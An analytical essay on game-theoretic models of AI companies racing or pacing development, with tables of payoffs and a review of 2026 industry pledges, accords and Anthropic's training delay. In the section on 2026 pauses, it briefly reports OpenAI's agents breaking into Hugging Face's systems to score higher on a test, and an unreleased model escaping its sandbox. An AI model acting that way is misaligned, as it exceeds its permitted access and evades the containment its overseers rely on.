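Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits occurs at hazard rate λ. A pause removes this danger only once the threshold has caught up with the frontier, whereas in the earlier model the danger disappeared as soon as both firms stopped.

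Until a disaster happens, a firm earns a flow profit of

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example has α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and g = 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm's own racing adds 20% a year to its profits, its rival's racing takes away 10%, and both firms discount the future at 30% a year. For simplicity, suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

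If two level firms start at the threshold and pace forever, moving at speed g, each firm's expected future profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4

times its current profit per unit of time, or four years' worth of current profit if the unit is ten years. If both race forever, the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), which is 0.345 at a hazard of 0.9. Racing makes profits grow twice as fast, but at this hazard the growth isn't worth the danger.

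### If each firm had to choose once

The table shows what a firm would earn at three levels of hazard if each firm had to commit forever to racing or pacing.

| Hazard | Races while its rival paces | Both pace | Both race | Paces while its rival races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
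| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Coordination problem |

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm races whatever its rival does, and both do better than if both had paced. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and the single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* have the same order. At 0.9, each firm still races whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both paced, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.2, a firm does better by pacing if its rival paces and by racing if its rival races, so the firms face a coordination problem in which each has to guess what the other will do. The game changes type at hazards of 0.5 and 1.

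People often disagree about which game best describes an AI race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, accepts the prisoner's dilemma as a model of nuclear arms races but objects to applying it to AI. Katzke and Futerman also reject it for AI and instead propose a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination problem. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

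A state's choice can also depend on its guess about what its rival will do. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the state holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. If it put the rival's chance at 5%, it would hold back.

### How reacting changes the game

The calculation in the table assumes that a firm can race while its rival keeps pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the firm speed up and can respond at once. It has good reason to respond, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a follower that catches up earns more without adding any risk.

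At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that breaks away therefore never gets the 0.417 it would earn by racing alone. It ends up in a race between two nearly level firms, which is worth 0.345, instead of the 0.4 it could have had by pacing. Because firms can react, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem.

The main theorem concerns strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on both firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold, and not on past behaviour. With the numbers of the example:

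- Below a hazard of 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms pacing forever.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. This is how much faster each firm's profit grows when both firms race instead of pacing, since their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g. Both prefer to race if that extra profit growth exceeds the hazard.

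The upper limit, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress lowers the leader's profit whether or not the leader slows down, so the leader counts only the effect of its own speed, which is 1 here. If the hazard is above this limit, the leader would rather slow down and stay at the threshold, at least until its rival catches up.

Business stealing creates the range between the two limits, which has a width of (1 − g)β. A firm that expects its rival to race anyway ignores the harm that their joint speed does to its own profits. If β were 0, meaning neither firm took business from the other, the range would disappear. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the range would stretch from 0.1 to 1.

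In their model of two states, Roussel and colleagues call the corresponding situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, in order of rising danger. In a fourth situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard also races in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, but this does no harm because the laggard slows down once it catches up.

### Slowing down first

Whether a firm gains by pacing first depends on how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes racing worth the same as it would be at a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader gets 0.345 if it races. If it paces, it gets 0.370 if the rival also starts to pace after catching up, but 0.340 if the rival races past the threshold.

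By these figures, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will join in. A firm that knows the game well would need fairly little trust in its rival to try. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure not to slow down alone. This suggests that many companies either see less danger than in this example or expect their rivals to keep going.

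Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side promise to restrain itself if the other side does too. The other side can then agree to slow down without fearing that it will be the only one to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma with no way to respond to the other side's choice, such a promise would need outside enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it.

The claim that racing can't survive above a hazard of 1 also needs a qualification, because it depends on what a firm would do if it had a lead. When two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. If each is convinced that the other will race no matter what, both race, however great the hazard. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that a strategy be a firm's best choice from every position, including one in which it is ahead.

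### When the firms themselves prefer to race

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm's future is worth 0.435 if both race and 0.4 if both pace. An agreement to pace would cost them money, so by their own standard they don't underinvest in safety. But racing has a 26% chance of causing a disaster within one unit of time, and a disaster is certain if they race forever. The firms accept this risk because they discount the distant future and would lose only their profits in a disaster.

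A disaster may cost other people far more than it costs the firms. Suppose the cost to outsiders is a fixed amount, and society discounts the future as the firms do. Pacing then becomes better for society once this cost exceeds 0.77 times one firm's current profit per unit of time, which is slightly less than the two firms' combined value when they pace. This rough calculation ignores customers' gains from better AI. A disaster that killed people or wrecked an economy would cost outsiders much more than this threshold, so firms at this level of danger need outside rules, and better coordination among themselves would achieve nothing.

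Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own profits. If company leaders also cared about the wider losses, they would pace over a larger range.

### Faster safety progress

Both limits fall as safety research speeds up. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3 leaves only pacing, whereas it left only racing at g = 0.5. A firm gains little by racing if safety knowledge allows it to move at 90% of full speed anyway.

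This result partly depends on the hazard being the same at every distance above the threshold. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance, firms that race only slightly faster than safety advances stay close to the threshold for a long time and run little risk. With the example's other numbers, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 as long as each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. If each unit adds less than 2, the firms never pace. But at high values of g, the race is also much less dangerous.

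### Starting from above the threshold

So far the firms in the model have started at or near the threshold. Many people who want to slow AI development believe capability has already outrun safety. If so, pacing is harder to achieve, because the firms first have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause they are still in danger, and their profits don't grow.

At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms will pause only if the frontier is at most about 0.06 above the threshold. With a gap of that size, safety needs about 0.12 units of time to catch up, or 15 months if the unit is ten years. If the gap is any larger, both firms would rather race forever, even if each could be sure the other would pause. The reason is similar to the one in the earlier model, where firms that already faced a high lasting hazard had little left to lose.

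Two firms that would pace if they began early enough may therefore race if they begin a little too late. A leader may also race briefly before it pauses. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader already above the threshold gains by going a little further before it waits for its rival and for safety.

### What threats add

The equilibria above hold without punishment, because a follower catches up for its own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh also ask what happens when firms can respond to the whole history of the competition, as they can in repeated play. For example, the firms could use a grim trigger, in which both pace until one departs from the agreed path and then both race forever.

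A firm can always race, and its rival can't go faster than a racing firm, so no punishment can make a firm that is level with its rival worse off than it would be in a joint race. A firm that breaks the agreement gets exactly the joint-race payoff. The threat of punishment therefore sustains permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as a joint race to each firm, now and at every later level of capability. With exponential profits, this again requires a hazard of at least 0.5. Memory of past behaviour doesn't make permanent pacing possible in any case where it wasn't already possible.

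Fudenberg and Koh prove this for hazards up to (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, because the threat is credible in that range. At higher hazards, a leader would not want to carry out the threat, but the firms also don't need it.

Strategies that depend on history can, however, support other arrangements, some of them more dangerous than pacing. With exponential profits, the firms may earn more together when one of them is ahead. If the leader is at level 1, their joint profit is 7.8 when the other firm is at level 0 and 5.4 when both are at level 1. The firms can share this gain by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can be worth more to both firms than pacing if the hazard lies between the two limits and r + λ is less than α. A discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 meet these conditions. The first turn takes the frontier above the safety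 threshold, so the firms run a risk that pacing would avoid, even though they are cooperating.

Such schemes depend on patience. If the hazard is below 0.5 and r + λ is more than

(α² + β²)/(α − β),

which is 5 here, two level firms at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium, whatever threats or promises they make. At a hazard of 0.3, the discount rate would have to be above 4.7. The example's rate of 3 is too low for this proof, which leaves open whether the firms could agree on something other than racing or permanent pacing.

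Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, provided that safety advances at more than half of full speed and r is greater than α. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in control of the frontier. The rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so it has reason to be cautious, which protects both firms. Each firm can therefore count on a minimum payoff, which rules out any equilibrium so dangerous that the firms would get less than that minimum.

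### Why patience isn't enough

The folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory, seems to allow more. In a game that repeats forever, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. A player who cheats gains once but is then punished for a long time. The more players care about the future, the more this punishment deters them.

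The simplest repeated-game models assume that every round is the same as the last, but in an AI race capability accumulates. Stafford and Trager, in *IAEA Solution*, criticise repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out stocks of weapons or knowledge that last from one period to the next. Folk theorems exist for games with changing conditions, but they need extra assumptions. According to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), the version by Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2011) requires that all players but one can always steer the game to whatever state they want. Nobody can do that in an AI race if firms never lose capability and a disaster is permanent.

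Patience also matters less when rivals react at once, because cheating then brings no temporary gain for a later punishment to outweigh. A firm compares a future of pacing with a future of racing. With a constant hazard, the limits of 0.5 and 1 don't depend on the discount rate. Patience helps when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger in a race then comes late.

The firms also cannot be as patient as the folk theorem requires. Their discount rate has to stay above α − β, because otherwise profits would grow faster than the firms discount them, and a race without a disaster would have infinite value.

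### Models that rivals can't see

All of this assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. Since AI companies can keep their newest models to themselves, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden from the rival.

A firm that secretly starts to race now has a period in which its rival continues to pace. When the rival finds out and races too, the firm is ahead by (1 − g)L and keeps that lead for good. At a hazard of 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth

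0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, this value is 0.345, the same as in a joint race. With a very long lag, it approaches the 0.417 that a firm would earn by racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma. It exceeds 0.4, the value of pacing, once the lag is longer than about 0.61. By the end of a lag that long, the firm has a lead of 0.3, and its profits are 36% higher than those of a firm level with its rival at the same frontier. Secrecy can therefore turn the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

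The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, calculated from the same formula for two discount rates.

| Hazard | Longest lag if r = 3 | Longest lag if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

Patience matters again here, because cheating brings a gain before the rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that discount the future half as heavily can tolerate more than twice the lag. Above a hazard of 1, no lag is too long, since racing isn't worthwhile even against a rival that never reacts. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

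If a unit of time is ten years, a lag of 0.61 is about six years, far longer than AI companies keep their models to themselves. But the limit shrinks as the industry speeds up. If profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, a lag of 0.61 would be about seven months. A company that used AI to accelerate its own research could also build a larger hidden lead in the same time.

In the earlier model, faster detection could sometimes undermine restraint, because each firm wanted to stop second. In this model, faster detection never makes pacing harder. A firm that slows down can speed up again, so it loses little by slowing down first.

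Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on models before release. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. One of their sample disclosures allocates 64% of computing power to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. A rival could notice a shift towards research before the shift led to a better model. But the same amount of computing power may produce very different progress in two companies, so rivals would learn less from these figures than from an inspection of the models.

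The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 assesses the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. If an unreleased model could cause a disaster, racing in secret would be more dangerous for the firm and so less tempting, but its rival would also be in danger without knowing it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

#### Two firms

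With a third firm, the result depends on where its customers come from. If it takes business from each of the others at the same rate β, three firms that race together gain nothing, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. They would all prefer pacing at any hazard, but racing would still be an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1, so the range in which they need to coordinate would double. If two rivals together take only as much business as one did before, the limits do not change.

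Either way, a single firm that won't slow down is enough to keep the frontier moving, and each additional firm makes it more likely that such a firm exists. For the earlier model, where stops are permanent, Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound on the frontier extends to any number of firms, but only if all of them are rational and observe one another clearly.

#### Safety progress that nobody pays for

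The threshold advances at speed g whatever the firms do. If firms had to pay for safety, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each would be tempted to leave it to the other. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing for each firm by about 4%, from 0.400 to 0.417. Each firm would spend up to 4% of its value on this increase, although it is worth twice as much to the two together.

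If underfunding safety lowered g from 0.5 to 0.25, the limits would rise to 0.75 and 1.5. Firms that would have paced at a hazard of 0.7 would then race. Safety research funded by governments or foundations could therefore help companies restrain themselves, as well as make each system safer.

#### A hazard that everyone knows

Suppose one firm believes that the hazard is 0.3 and the other that it is 0.9. The less worried firm prefers racing to any agreement. The more worried firm does better to race as well, since it would only lose its position by slowing down alone. The less worried firm therefore determines how fast both go, much as the competitor that most wants to win does in Polborn's model. Evidence that convinced only the more worried firm would not change what either firm does.

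The firms must also know where the threshold is. In reality, development at the pace of safety research would still carry some danger. That alone wouldn't change the comparison between pacing and racing much, because it depends on how much danger racing adds. If pacing had a hazard of 0.2, the firms would prefer it only if racing had a hazard of at least 0.7.

#### Profits that grow at a steady rate

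With exponential profits, each step forward raises profits by the same percentage, however advanced the technology is. If the market stopped growing as AI improved, so that α fell to β, firms would prefer joint pacing at any hazard.

An expected jump in profits has the opposite effect and favors racing. Suppose that each firm's profits would triple once its capability rose by another 0.2, perhaps because AI could then do most research. Racing firms would get there in 0.2 units of time and pacing firms in 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, racing would be worth 0.73 and pacing 0.69, although pacing would be clearly better without the jump. Both firms would get the higher profits, and neither would gain at the other's expense. For firms to pace permanently, pacing has to beat racing at every future level of capability, so expecting one such jump is enough to rule it out.

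## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier development

In autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The same few companies have competed through many generations of AI, so these events offer some evidence on whether rivals that compete repeatedly will hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back if racing is dangerous enough and each firm can see what the other is doing and trusts it to hold back too.

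### Pauses and proposals

The first slowdown followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole industry.

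In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

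Under the plan, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow development, but it would let others check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

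Altman backed the idea within days. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident in US companies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably too. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry shouldn't police itself. Praise for a plan is also weak evidence of cooperation, because a company that intends to keep racing can praise it just as easily.

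### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that these controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text leaves room for turning the four layers into law later.

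Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it lets each lab choose its own speed, and audits don't change the value of arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but labs would go faster in response, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain. Making the four layers compulsory would not slow the race either, because the law would still let each lab set its own pace.

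The labs in Gan's model can't react to one another, so the model can't show whether audits would build trust between them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators could help labs trust each other. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The essay proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. The law would also let the government block dangerous training or releases, and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under that limit, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to make future models more capable.

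Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

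Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

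The waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept it throughout the takeoff. The table shows Lifland's median estimates of when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. The last column shows the delay to superintelligence, which Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

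| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even the proposed legal limit would therefore fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when he ought to stop.

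In Gan's model, delays like these reduce risk very little. If all three labs arrived three days later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74.8%. If a single lab cut its research from 50% to 10% of its computing power for the whole takeoff, the probability would fall only to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab did the same.

The delay may not reduce Anthropic's chances much either. Under the same model's contest formula, a lab that arrived six weeks behind two rivals that tied would have a 31% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. If the delay postpones arrival by only a few days, the loss is close to zero.

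OpenAI responded the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published an essay calling on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it may exceed human intelligence, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. So far as is known, no rival had matched Anthropic's delay or its waiting period by early December.

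### Obstacles outside the models

#### Antitrust law

The formal models leave out legal risk, but real competitors that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rival firms. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

The accord raises a similar problem, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Under a common rule, customers would get more computing power at each level of capability but wait longer for better models, so it is unclear whether they would gain overall.

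#### Government and China

The U.S. government could make a common rule lawful, but it has little interest in slowing down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump responded to the calls for restraint by writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the industry accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

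Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which limits how long American companies could slow down without an agreement with China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

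#### Investors and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic need better models to justify their valuations, and Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. Restraint can also put off customers. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some startups.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day it announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Investors may have welcomed the caution or concluded that six weeks would cost the company very little, but one morning's trading can't show which.

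### Early cooperation or a gesture

These events could be the start of cooperation. Anthropic acted without being forced to by an accident or a legal duty, and OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with their own proposal. A company unsure of its rivals might well begin with a small step and watch what they do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why such a company might not go further alone. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, then by its own estimate, stopping while the rival continues makes a good outcome less likely.

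Amodei also describes a way for restraint to spread that the models leave out. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, so this is a poor reason to race for first.

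So far, however, the steps look too small to change the race. The only voluntary delay not prompted by an accident postpones dangerous capabilities by days, and Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants in law. The companies may also have reacted to the same scare rather than to each other. OpenAI paused after its own agents caused trouble, and Amodei cites the same incident as a reason to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just occasional decisions to slow down.

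Antitrust law makes the companies' motives harder to judge. If one company slowed down and another said it was following, that statement would be good evidence of cooperation but could also look like evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies that respond to each other therefore have a reason to describe every slowdown as their own decision.

The companies' next decisions will be more informative. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait beyond January if its security and alignment work falls short, according to 凤凰网. If the company started training anyway because a rival had released a stronger model, competition would still be determining the pace of development. A delay at OpenAI or Google would be better evidence of cooperation if it came soon after Anthropic's and no accident explained it.

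Evaluators inside Anthropic could also check what the company did with the six weeks. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the company may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If the share of computing power devoted to capabilities research didn't fall, the delay only changed the order of the work.

If several companies adopted waiting periods and one dropped its own, the others might shorten theirs, then lengthen them again once that company reinstated its waiting period. Of all the evidence that the companies' restraint depended on one another's behaviour, as it does in a repeated game, this would be the hardest to fake.
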